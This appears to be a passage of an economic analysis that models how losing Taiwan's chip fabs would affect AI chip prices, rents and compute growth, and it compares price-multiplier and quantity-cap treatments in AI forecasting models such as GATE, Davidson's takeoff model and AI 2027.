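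Purchase prices can also jump before computing time becomes scarce. Closing the fabs does not immediately reduce the number of installed chips, and owners cannot store idle hours to sell next year, so short-term rents should rise only moderately at first. But a chip can be kept and rented out later, so its purchase price should rise at once to reflect the rents that buyers expect. Customers might also rush to sign long leases, which would take chips off the short-term market and raise the hourly rent for everyone else.

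A forecast of what a company pays to rent computers for a training run should use the rental multiple, while a forecast of hardware purchases for a new data centre should use the multiple for chips. In the four-year example at ε = 1, the chip multiple is more than twice the rental multiple in the first year.

### What buyers can pay

At ε = 0.5, rents in the table reach 38 times trend by the third year. Most uses of a chip could not bring in enough revenue to cover that.

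Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that Apple allows some of its software engineers to use up to $300 of tokens a day. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and model providers charge by the token. The same use would cost $3,000 a day per engineer if token prices rose tenfold, and $30,000 if they rose a hundredfold. Long before that, an employer would cut back or hire more people. The cost of human labour limits the price of any AI work that people can also do, and demand becomes more elastic as the price approaches that limit.

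Users can also get more from each chip-hour. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, those willing to pay will bid up the price of access to the most capable models, everyday users will move to smaller and cheaper ones, and AI companies will put more work into serving models efficiently. Such changes take time, so ε should be higher over several years than over a few weeks.

Chips used for training bring in no revenue until the model is finished, so the price a laboratory will pay for them depends on the revenue it expects from the model and on whether its investors expect the same. This makes it harder to put an upper limit on demand for training than on demand for running existing models. A laboratory that believes its next model will be worth a trillion dollars might pay far more for chips than revenue from its current customers would cover.

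Buyers would still have to find the money. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that AI capital spending might soon exceed $1 trillion a year, financed mostly by the cash flows of companies such as Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon and by the bond market. If half of that goes on chips, the tenfold rise in spending on new chips that the formula gives at ε = 0.5 would take $5 trillion a year, about as much as the sovereign wealth funds of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold altogether. Once buyers have borrowed all they can, their budgets are fixed. Their demand then behaves as if ε were 1, and a 90 percent cut in new chips can raise the purchase price at most tenfold, or twentyfold if they double their budgets.

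Some buyers would drop out early as prices rose. The smaller specialist cloud companies, often called neoclouds, are reportedly in a weaker financial position than the large ones, and Epoch AI thinks a 10 to 20 percent rise in total costs could end some data centre projects. Bidding among the largest technology companies would then set the price.

A war over Taiwan would also damage the economy in which these companies sell. Walters, in *Losing Taiwan's Semiconductors Would Devastate the US Economy*, cites an estimate that the loss of the island's chips could affect up to $1.6 trillion of American output, or about 8 percent of GDP. That is the output exposed to the loss, so the actual fall in GDP could be smaller. The formula can include a recession by dividing the quantity ratio by *d*, the demand that would remain at the old price, as a share of trend:

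price ratio = (quantity ratio ÷ *d*)^(−1/ε)

With supply at 55 percent of trend and ε = 0.5, a recession that cuts demand by a fifth lowers the rent from 3.3 to 2.1 times trend. If demand also fell to 55 percent of trend, rents would stay at trend. Investors alone could cause much of that fall, since a company that can no longer sell bonds drops out of the market even if its customers are still buying. Military demand for computing could instead raise total demand.

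### Who collects the scarcity profit

The price of an AI chip is already far above the cost of making it. Epoch AI illustrates this with a chip that Nvidia sells for $40,000 at a gross margin of 75 percent. Nvidia keeps $30,000 as gross profit and pays $10,000 to its suppliers, mainly TSMC. If the suppliers have an operating margin of 50 percent, they spend about $5,000 to make the chip, including overheads.

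When chips sell for eight times their cost, sellers already have every reason to make as many as they can. Tripling the price would add to their profits but give them no new reason to produce more. The way a fab's costs are structured also encourages full production. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) reports that equipment makes up an average of 84 percent of the lifetime cost of TSMC's wafers, and 88 percent at 5 nm. A manufacturer pays for that equipment before making the first wafer. Materials and labour are cheap by comparison, so the owner will run a working fab as hard as possible at almost any price. The elasticity of supply is therefore very low until someone builds more capacity.

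Suppose the clearing price of Epoch AI's chip triples to $120,000. The extra $80,000 goes to whichever company can raise its price. If the suppliers are bound by old contracts and still charge $10,000, Nvidia's gross profit grows from $30,000 to $110,000. If a single packaging company outside Taiwan controls the scarcest step, it can demand a large part of the increase. Memory makers would have less bargaining power because they would have HBM to spare. If Nvidia kept its price at $40,000, any buyer who managed to get a chip would gain the $80,000, either by renting it out at the scarcity rent or by using it instead of renting one.

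Companies that already own chips gain when prices rise. A cloud company with a million chips could charge higher rents for all of them as its leases expire. A laboratory that owns its chips would pay no more than before to use them, though it would give up the income from renting them to others. A forecast that applies the higher price to all of a laboratory's compute therefore overstates its spending if it owns much of its hardware.

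Prices might also differ between regions. In Miao's model, manufacturers choose how much capacity to build and where before they know whether trade will break down. If it does, each manufacturer can sell in a market only what its local plants can produce. A region without a packaging line could then buy no new AI chips at any price, even while another region still had some. This is an extreme case, since Korea, Japan and the United States would probably keep trading after a closure of Taiwan, but export controls could produce a milder version.

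### What is known about the elasticity of demand

No published estimate covers the demand for AI chips as a whole. The closest ones are for cloud computing and for tokens.

Hull and Sattath collect three studies of cloud computing. One estimates an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early public cloud in 2013. Another, from 2026, finds averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines (shares of a physical computer that customers rent), with only one category of large customers slightly above 1. The third estimates about 0.5 in a market where customers choose between a fixed price and a cheaper, interruptible service. Hull and Sattath point out that none of these studies measures demand for computing in general. Most of the customers were probably running websites and business software, which have little in common with a training run.

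*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary estimates of just above 1 for the short-run price elasticities of demand for language models. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a blog analysis by whoisnnamdi, finds an elasticity of almost exactly 1 in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. It also finds that price explains only 18 percent of the variation in a given model's token volume.

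Estimates of ε from individual models tend to be too high for this purpose. When one model becomes more expensive, its users can switch to a rival, so its sales fall even if total use of AI does not. After a loss of fabs, the costs of running all models would rise together, and switching between equally demanding models would save nothing. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, distinguishes demand for individual models from total demand, and describes total demand as inelastic (ε below 1). It finds that businesses with important tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists move to cheaper models.

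In *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), by contrast, Pass uses a theoretical model that assumes the demand for running AI models has a price elasticity (ε) above 1, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. This assumption fits falling prices better than rising ones. A company that has built its work around a cheap service may keep paying when the price goes up, at least until it can reorganise.

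Tokens are also an imperfect stand-in for chips. Providers can absorb part of a rise in rents by accepting lower margins, or serve the same tokens with fewer chip-hours, and token data exclude demand for training.

Rents are more direct evidence, because chips really were scarce in 2026. 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) reported in June that the hourly rent of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, had risen from $2.63 to $5.10, and that of an H100 on a one-year lease from $1.70 to $2.35. On-demand capacity had sold out, which suggests that even these prices were below the market-clearing level. In September, 정 gave rents of $3.28 for the H100, $4.56 for the H200 and $6.75 for the B200, from the trading platform Ornn. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reports that the cloud company raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from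 October. By 28 November, the B200 stood at $9.52 and the newer B300 at $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

These price series differ considerably. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of actual transactions with the median advertised rate across 36 listings, which was $3.53, or 29 percent higher. Ornn's H100 price moved between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within a month. Large customers, who rent most of the chips, sign private contracts that such indices may miss altogether.

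Even perfect price data would not be enough to work out ε, because demand was growing at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed has been growing about tenfold. It treats the second figure as a rough guide to demand and stresses that the comparison is very uncertain. If demand at constant prices grew tenfold a year, it would have outgrown supply by a factor of 1.57 in five months. The B200's rent rose by a factor of 1.87 between the June and November reports, if the two are comparable. Together these figures imply an ε of about 0.7. If demand was instead growing sixfold a year, the same rents imply about 0.4, and if it was growing twentyfold, about 1.2. Economists normally solve this problem by finding something that changes the price without changing demand. Miao, for example, uses the prices of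 older chips to estimate the demand for advanced ones, but nobody seems to have done this for AI computing.

Most of these estimates fall between 0.5 and 1.2, a range that gives very different prices. With the stock at 55 percent of trend, rents would be between 1.6 and 3.3 times trend. With the stock at 16 percent, as in the third year of the table, they would be between 4.5 and 38 times trend. The deeper the shortage, the more rents depend on which estimate is used, and nobody has measured this number well. The limits on what buyers can pay do make the highest rents unlikely.

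### The trade commission's 59 percent

In November 2023, Lin Jones and colleagues at the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that studies trade, released *U.S. Exposure to the Taiwanese Semiconductor Industry*, a working paper that estimates how much losing Taiwan's chips would raise prices. *The United States-Taiwan Trade and Investment* (Krulikowski and Thome 2024), a later staff briefing, cites a version dated March 2024. According to a summary by ITIF, an American think tank for technology policy, the paper finds that Taiwan makes 44.2 percent of the logic chips that the United States imports, and that a major disruption of that trade would raise the price American producers pay by 59 percent. Domestic output would grow by 5 percent at most, because companies cannot expand a fab the way they might add a production line to an ordinary factory.

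These results imply a very low elasticity of supply. If a 59 percent rise in price increases the supply of chips by at most 5 percent, the elasticity is about 0.1 or less. The demand formula gives a similar price rise if one treats imports as the whole supply, removes 44.2 percent of them and sets ε to about 1.3. This calculation is useful only for comparison with the examples above, because it leaves out domestic production and any extra imports from other countries.

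The 59 percent is an average over all logic chips, most of which have little to do with AI. Like the capacity shares for the whole chip industry, it gives little information about AI chips, and it leaves out packaging.

An average of this kind is compatible with almost any price for AI chips. Suppose AI chips make up 5 percent of spending on logic chips and their price rises tenfold. If the price of other logic chips rises by only 15 percent, the average increase is 59 percent. The average would be the same if all logic chips became 59 percent more expensive.

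The estimate also describes a single disruption to a market of roughly constant size, whereas AI compute is on a steep growth trend. At ε = 1, a rent 59 percent above trend corresponds to a stock at 63 percent of trend. In the example where the stock was due to double each year and nine-tenths of the new chips are missing, the stock falls below 63 percent of trend within the first year.

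## Entering the loss as a higher price or as a limit on quantity

The trade commission's 59 percent figure is a price increase, so a modeller can enter it in a spending forecast by dividing the number of chips each budget buys by 1.59. The estimate that a tenth of packaging capacity would survive is a quantity. The spending identity has no term for it, so the modeller has to convert it into a price or add a limit to the formula.

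### Two formulas that agree for a single year

A price multiplier makes every chip *m* times as expensive and lets buyers have as many as they can pay for:

compute = spending ÷ (*m* × old price)

A quantity cap puts a ceiling *K* on what the surviving factories can deliver in the period:

compute = the smaller of (spending ÷ old price) and *K*

In both formulas the old price is the one the forecast already had for that year, so it includes any expected improvement in price-performance.

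If buyers could afford more than *K* at the old price, the cap binds. The two formulas then give the same answer when

*m* = (spending ÷ old price) ÷ *K*

which is the amount buyers wanted at the old price divided by the amount available. In the earlier invented example, buyers with $500 billion wanted 10 million chips at the old price and the factories made 2 million, so *m* is 5. The same calculation works for any budget and any binding cap, so a modeller who needs a forecast for one year, with one budget, can use either formula.

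The formulas give different results when spending changes. Suppose buyers spend another $500 billion. Under the multiplier, the price stays at five times the old price and they get 4 million chips, twice as many as before. Under the cap, they still get 2 million and pay ten times the old price. One buyer can then get more chips by outbidding another, but the total doesn't rise. The elasticity of supply is infinite under the multiplier and zero under a binding cap.

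The same thing happens in reverse if investors get scared and budgets halve to $250 billion. The multiplier then gives only 1 million chips, which would leave half of the surviving factories' output unsold during a shortage. Under the cap, buyers still take all 2 million, at $125,000 each. Spending would replace the cap as the limit on the number of chips only if it fell below $100 billion.

A modeller can also go wrong by raising the price without adjusting the budget. At ε = 0.5, a 90 percent cut in supply raises the price 100-fold and spending tenfold. If the modeller enters that price but leaves spending on trend, the forecast gives buyers a hundredth of the old quantity, although the factories still make a tenth of it. At ε = 2, the price rises 3.2-fold, and trend spending would buy about three times as many chips as the factories make. Changing the price alone is correct only at ε =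 1. With a binding cap, ε affects the price but not the quantity, so a modeller who wants only the quantity doesn't need to know ε.

### Four years after a closure

The difference between the formulas grows over time because AI spending was due to grow quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an analysis Epoch AI published in October 2026, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table's baseline is the compute that buyers were due to add each year, set at 1 for the first year after a closure and growing at that rate. The table compares a price that stays ten times higher, with spending on trend, to a cap that starts at a tenth of the baseline and grows 1.3-fold a year.

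| Year | Baseline additions | Constant tenfold price | Cap growing 1.3-fold a year | Price multiplier that would match the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 19 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 37 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 1.56 | 0.22 | 71 |
| Total | 25.4 | 2.5 | 0.62 | |

Both forecasts start at a tenth of the baseline, but the constant price multiplier gives four times as much compute as the cap over the four years, and seven times as much in the last year. To keep matching the cap, the multiplier would have to almost double every year.

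These inputs are illustrative. The starting level of a tenth comes from the lower estimates of surviving packaging capacity. If three-tenths survived and the modeller reduced the multiplier to match, both totals would triple and their ratio would stay the same. The 1.3-fold growth rate matters more, and it is a guess. It is a rate for compute, so it includes gains from better chip designs as well as new factories. romeo expected compute per unit of chip area to improve 1.35-fold a year in the near term. If that continued after a closure, a cap growing 1.3-fold would mean the surviving factories added no output. The next table therefore tries other rates, again starting from 0.1.

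| Yearly growth of the cap | Four-year total | Price multiplier that would match it in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no growth) | 0.40 | 156 |
| 1.3 | 0.62 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 46 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 6.0 | 19.9 | 1 (the cap no longer binds) |

At 2.5-fold growth, the cap and the constant price give identical results. Choosing a constant multiplier therefore assumes that the surviving factories can expand as fast as the whole industry did with Taiwan included. Packaging might expand that fast for a while, since TSMC's capacity grew about 2.2-fold a year between 2023 and 2025 and better designs would increase the compute from each line. Logic fabs almost certainly could not. The sixfold rate also has a precedent in 2023, when buyers rushed to order Nvidia's H100, but all of TSMC's fabs were running then and AI used only a small part of their advanced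 output.

The chips already installed narrow the difference. If the first year's baseline addition of 1 would have raised the installed stock 2.6-fold, the recent annual rate, the stock at the time of the closure was 0.625. Four years later it would have reached 26 on trend, but it reaches only 3.2 (12 percent of trend) under the constant price and 1.2 (5 percent) under the cap. A fourfold gap in new compute therefore becomes a 2.5-fold gap in usable compute.

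### From lost compute to lost time

Readers of a forecast usually want to know how many years a closure would delay AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides a way to estimate this. The paper measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

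Their model has two equations. *Y* is the time horizon, *C* the compute used for training, *E* the compute used for experiments, and *A* the efficiency of the algorithms:

*Y* = F(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

According to the first equation, better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute. In the second, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments. The parameter λ describes how much additional experiments help, and β how much harder it becomes to raise efficiency by a further one percent as algorithms improve. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a laboratory's research compute, the model reduces to

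growth rate of *Y* = *c* × growth rate of (*C* + *E*)

where *c* is a constant. When compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

The constant comes from OpenAI's history. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the company's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and compared it with the time horizons of its models. Both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. Because two series rising steadily together is weak evidence that one causes the other, the researchers also checked the first equation on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. One common slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon across 30 data points, and 95 percent after an adjustment for inefficient training. At that slope, ten times the training compute raises the horizon about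 2.8-fold. The researchers don't consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model with a 50 percent chance of completing month-long tasks then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. If returns to compute also diminish, as the flattening may indicate, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

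The compute path behind these results is a forecast of OpenAI's spending, which Whitfill and colleagues converted into FLOP by assuming that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Their web tool converts any budget a user enters in the same way, so a budget that stays on trend produces no delay even if the fabs have closed. The tool also accepts a compute path in FLOP, which lets a modeller enter a quantity cap.

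Under the rule, the time horizon in the four-year example depends only on how much compute has grown, so the delay is the time by which compute lags behind trend, whatever the value of *c*. Suppose a laboratory's research compute grows in line with the world's installed stock. After four years at a constant tenfold price, the stock has grown fivefold, which would have taken 1.7 years on trend, so progress is 2.3 years behind. Under the cap, the stock has only doubled, which would have taken about 0.7 years on trend, so progress is 3.3 years behind.

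The two forecasts diverge much further after that. Under the constant price, growth eventually returns to 2.5-fold a year, and the delay levels off at about 2.5 years. If the cap keeps growing 1.3-fold a year, the delay keeps lengthening, and the level of compute that the trend would have reached in year 4 arrives more than twelve years late. This is not a prediction, since companies would be building new fabs. If the cap grew 1.3-fold a year for four years and then threefold a year as those fabs opened, the delay would be about four years.

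The rule probably exaggerates the effect of a sudden stop. It assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute does. Whitfill and colleagues justify this by showing that the adjustment takes only months while compute is growing fast. In their equations, the half-life of the adjustment is ln 2 ÷ (λ × growth rate of *E*). With λ = 1, the half-life is about nine months on trend but four years under the cap, because researchers keep finding improvements with the chips they have. If β is also 1, the four years under the cap bring as much progress as 1.3 years on trend, rather than the 0.7 years the rule implies. A laboratory could also move chips from serving customers to research.

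A larger uncertainty is how much AI can improve through software alone. Whitfill and colleagues make compute for experiments the only input to better algorithms, which explicitly rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. In their model, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by 50 percent, or by 45 percent if human researchers are added as an input. Adding AI researchers could change the result much more.

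Events since the paper appeared have made this assumption harder to defend. The paper starts from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Sales of computing power did not speed up to match. METR also studied research at the AI company Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

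Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a twofold speed-up from additional AI labour rules out the strongest claims that compute holds research back, but a bottleneck could still appear later. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect one. If most efficiency gains come from methods that help only at large scale, a chip shortage would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. AI systems doing research also need chips, so after a closure they would compete with training runs for the same stock. For the first few years, the delays of 2.3 and 3.3 years look more like upper estimates than central ones.

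### A cap in the gas market

The war with Iran in 2026 shows how a market behaves when a physical limit binds. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz on 28 February cut off about a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled to a liquid for shipping. By late April, the benchmark price had risen 35 percent in Europe and 51 percent in East Asia, according to *International LNG prices rise amid Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration. In the United States, the largest LNG exporter, the price of natural gas fell 9 percent.

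Foreign buyers had good reason to want cheap American gas, but they could get only as much as the export terminals could liquefy. The world had lost more than 10 billion cubic feet a day of gas supply, yet American exports rose only from 17.3 billion in February to 17.9 billion in March, still below the record of 18.4 billion set in December, before the closure. The terminals ran in March at 94 percent of the maximum the government allowed. Epoch AI explains that because the terminals were already full, European and Asian buyers could not bid up the price of gas inside the United States.

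Oil is a useful comparison because American oil sells at close to the world price. The EIA's October *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts the average international oil price at $96 a barrel in 2026, up from $69 in 2025, but the American gas price at $3.48 per million British thermal units, down from $3.53. A modeller who assumed that foreigners could buy any quantity of American gas at a higher price would have forecast a jump in exports and rising American gas prices.

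After a closure in Taiwan, packaging capacity would limit how much Korean memory could go into AI chips, just as terminal capacity limits how much American gas can be exported. The price of finished AI chips could rise tenfold while HBM became cheaper. In the gas market, companies that already held rights to the terminals' output captured the gap between domestic and export prices, and their margins soared within days, as Argus Media reported in *US LNG margins soar on Hormuz disruption* (2026).

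The limit on exports rose because of construction that had started before the war. The EIA's *U.S. LNG exports rose 23% in the first half of 2026* (2026) attributes the fastest growth since large-scale exports began in 2016 to new and expanded terminals. The EIA expected no further increase in the second half of the year, despite high prices abroad. Growth of 23 percent is close to the 1.3-fold rate in the four-year example, though the speed of building gas terminals is a poor guide to how quickly a company could build a packaging line.

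The limit was also partly legal. On 1 December the government authorised a 15.45 percent increase in exports from one Texas facility, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Approves Additional LNG Exports from Corpus Christi LNG* (2026). Governments could likewise change a cap on AI chips, for example if a country with working packaging lines restricted exports.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

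Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), well known among economists, addresses a different question from how to model the loss of fabs. It considers a planner who wants to control the output of some good, such as clean air, and can either set a price and let producers decide how much to make or order a quantity directly. If the planner knows all the costs and benefits, the choice makes no difference, because for every quantity there is a price that brings it about. The multiplier and the cap match in a single year for much the same reason.

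The choice matters when the planner is unsure of the producers' costs. Weitzman's measure of the advantage of prices over quantities is

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. Quantities are better when marginal benefit is steeper than marginal cost, because missing the target then does a lot of harm. Uncertainty about benefits has no effect on Δ if it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

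When capacity is fixed, marginal cost rises almost vertically at the limit, so C″ becomes very large and Δ approaches zero. Producers then make nearly the same amount under either kind of control. In the four-year example, however, the choice between a multiplier and a cap after a fab closure still changed the total fourfold.

In Weitzman's model, producers see the price and decide how much to make. A compute forecaster instead divides a budget by the price, which gives the quantity demanded without checking whether factories can produce it.

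A calculation in the same spirit can be made for forecasting error. Suppose the elasticities of demand (ε) and supply (η) are constant, and that unexpected shifts in demand and supply are unrelated. The forecaster sets the multiplier and the cap at their expected values, then learns the true level of demand and updates only the budget. Measured in logarithms, the average squared error in the quantity differs between the two methods by

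error with multiplier − error with cap = (variance of demand shifts) × (ε − η) ÷ (ε + η)

The cap is more accurate whenever demand is more elastic than supply. Under Weitzman's rule, setting quantities is better when demand is less elastic than supply. His comparison also depends on uncertainty about cost, whereas the forecaster's depends on uncertainty about demand.

For AI chips after a closure, ε is probably about 1, and the trade commission's estimates imply an η of about 0.1 or less. If ε is 1 and η is 0.1, buyers would get about 6.5 percent more chips if all budgets unexpectedly doubled. A forecaster using the cap would have predicted no increase, and one using the multiplier would have predicted twice as many chips.

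## What existing forecasting models do with a supply loss

Several published models use compute to forecast when advanced AI will arrive. A forecaster studying a closure of Taiwan's fabs could start from one of them, but would have to decide which input the closure changes. That choice is often awkward because researchers built these models to study investment and automation, assuming the fabs keep running.

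### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) extends Cotra's method by letting AI speed up both the economy that funds it and the research that improves it. It mainly estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive work to all of it. The official overview, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a median of 3.6 years for that stage and 2045 for its end. With newer data, the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), because compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected.

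The model has separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute. Part of each year's output is invested in the next year's capital and compute, and hardware research raises the amount of compute a dollar buys.

The overview includes no variable for the number of chips that fabs can make, so a modeller would have to enter a closure as lower investment or as lower hardware efficiency (less compute per dollar). Lower efficiency is the closer match, but it works like a price multiplier, so doubling spending still doubles the number of chips bought. This is a serious fault because the model includes a "wake-up", when people recognise AI's economic potential and start to invest more. If the wake-up came after the closure, the forecast would show compute rising sharply even though no factory could supply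 the chips.

In this model, research also improves hardware efficiency. A modeller who enters a closure this way treats the loss of factories as a loss of engineering knowledge, which researchers gradually recover. In reality, designers would still know how to make an efficient chip but would have nowhere to make it.

### GATE's rising cost curve

GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is Epoch AI's economic model of automation. An imaginary planner decides each year how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. Unlike Davidson's overview, *GATE* (2025) includes a supply curve for compute, which becomes steeper the faster buyers try to expand. In slightly simplified notation, its adjustment-cost equation is

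*S* = *Q* ÷ (χ × *a* × *H*) × [(*a* × *N* ÷ *Q* + 1)^χ − 1]

Here *S* is yearly spending on compute, *Q* is the installed stock, *N* is the compute added in a year, and *H* is the compute a dollar would buy if expansion were easy. The exponent χ sets how steeply costs rise, and the timescale *a* sets how slow an expansion must be to avoid high costs. By default, χ is 4 and *a* is 2 years, but users can set χ from 3 to 5 and *a* from 1 to 4 years.

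Without adjustment costs, the additions would cost *N* ÷ *H*. If *x* is the ratio of additions to the stock, *N* ÷ *Q*, then relative to that frictionless level

average cost = [(*a* × *x* + 1)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × *a* × *x*)

marginal cost = (*a* × *x* + 1)^(χ − 1)

When buyers add as much compute in a year as the whole existing stock, *x* is 1. At the default values, the average cost is then (3⁴ − 1) ÷ 8 = 10 times the frictionless level, and the last unit costs 3³ = 27 times that level. These figures and those that follow come from the cost equations alone, not from running GATE, in which the planner would also change how much to spend.

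Epoch AI based the two-year timescale on a sample of 635 fab projects, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. The exponent reflects a judgement that the chip supply chain is harder to expand than ordinary capital, and the paper describes these costs as highly uncertain. The default curve looks too steep for normal times. The stock has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, which corresponds to an *x* of about 0.96 in continuous time and implies an average cost about nine times the frictionless level. But buyers have not paid close to nine times the H100's price of about $40,000, which the paper uses to set *H*.

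#### What the equation misses

Closing Taiwan's fabs changes none of the quantities in the equation. The installed stock is intact, chip designs are as efficient as before, and the two cost settings are constants. If the modeller changes nothing else, buyers in the model can add as much compute in the year after the closure as in the year before, at the same cost.

The equation uses the installed stock of chips as a stand-in for the industry's capacity to produce more. That is reasonable while fabs and data centres grow together. After a fab closure, the world would have many chips and few fabs, so the equation would overstate capacity. If a war instead destroyed data centres and spared the fabs, the equation would raise the price of new chips because the stock was smaller, even though the capacity to make them was intact.

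The modeller has to change a setting to represent a loss. Suppose spending that used to buy additions equal to the whole stock now buys only a tenth as much. With the exponent at 4, the timescale has to rise from 2 years to 60, because (7⁴ − 1) ÷ 240 is again 10. The table compares what other levels of spending would then buy with what they would buy under a tenfold price multiplier and under a fixed cap. Additions are in multiples of the stock at the time of the closure.

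| Spending, relative to the old level | Additions before the loss (timescale 2) | Additions after the loss (timescale 60) | Tenfold price multiplier | Cap at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Same | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Double | 1.28 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Tenfold | 2.16 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Doubling the spending buys about 22 percent more compute, and raising it tenfold buys almost twice as much. The adjusted curve is therefore much closer to a cap than to a price multiplier, but it is still less steep than the evidence suggests. If the price equals marginal cost, the elasticity of supply in this equation is always above 1 ÷ (χ − 1), which is a third at the default exponent. The trade commission's estimates imply an elasticity of 0.1 or less, which would require an exponent above 11.

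Both values are far outside the ranges GATE offers its users. At the most severe settings in those ranges, an exponent of 5 and a timescale of 4 years, the old spending would still buy 47 percent of the old additions. Users can in principle enter more extreme values, but the solver may fail to find an answer.

#### Later years

The adjusted curve acts even more like a cap over time. GATE removes 30 percent of the stock each year for wear and obsolescence. Additions equal to a tenth of the stock don't replace that, so the stock shrinks, and in the equation a smaller stock makes further additions more expensive. Suppose spending, measured by the compute it would buy without adjustment costs, grows 1.7-fold a year, the stock's growth rate before the loss. In a year-by-year calculation, additions stay at about a tenth of the original stock for four years, while spending rises almost fivefold.

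That result may be plausible, but the equation's mechanism is wrong, since a fab doesn't become less productive when old chips fail in a data centre. The depreciation rate is also doubtful for a shortage. Epoch AI based it on failures among the 18,688 graphics processors of a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, and also cites obsolescence, which matters less when owners cannot get newer chips. Because the timescale is a constant, the cost curve would stay just as steep when new fabs opened, unless a modeller lowered the timescale again by hand.

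#### Other ways to enter the loss

Lowering *H* tenfold instead would make any addition ten times as expensive, which is a price multiplier. Research would then undo part of the loss, as in Davidson's model, because GATE's hardware equation makes improvements easier to find when efficiency is low. For the same research spending, hardware efficiency would grow at least 19 percent faster after a tenfold drop.

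GATE can also represent a tax on hardware or a limit on the size of training runs. A tax raises the price but doesn't limit the quantity. A limit on training runs restricts one use of compute, but the planner could keep buying chips to run existing models. The only hard ceiling on total compute is set by waste heat, and even its lowest setting is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the estimates of the world's compute stock that the paper cites.

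GATE also has no direct way to model an unexpected closure. In its standard version, the planner knows the whole future and chooses a path for the coming decades at once. If a modeller entered a closure for 2028, the planner could buy extra chips in 2026 and 2027. An optional version adds uncertainty, but only about how much compute is needed for automation. To make the closure a surprise, a modeller would have to run GATE up to that date, change the settings, and solve it again from the stock that existed then.

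### AI 2027's count of chips

The *Compute Forecast* behind AI 2027 (Romeo Dean, April 2025) is easier to adapt because it counts chips. It measures the world's stock in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing performance. The stock grows from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The annual growth rate is 2.25-fold, the product of the two rates given earlier for chip efficiency and silicon area.

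Dean forecast that the silicon area produced would grow 1.65-fold a year, based on packaging and HBM, which he expected to limit production through 2027. He expected capacity for each to double every year, but more complicated manufacturing to offset part of the gain. Wafers would run short only after 2027, slowing production growth to about 1.25-fold a year. A fab loss would enter this forecast directly as a cut in production.

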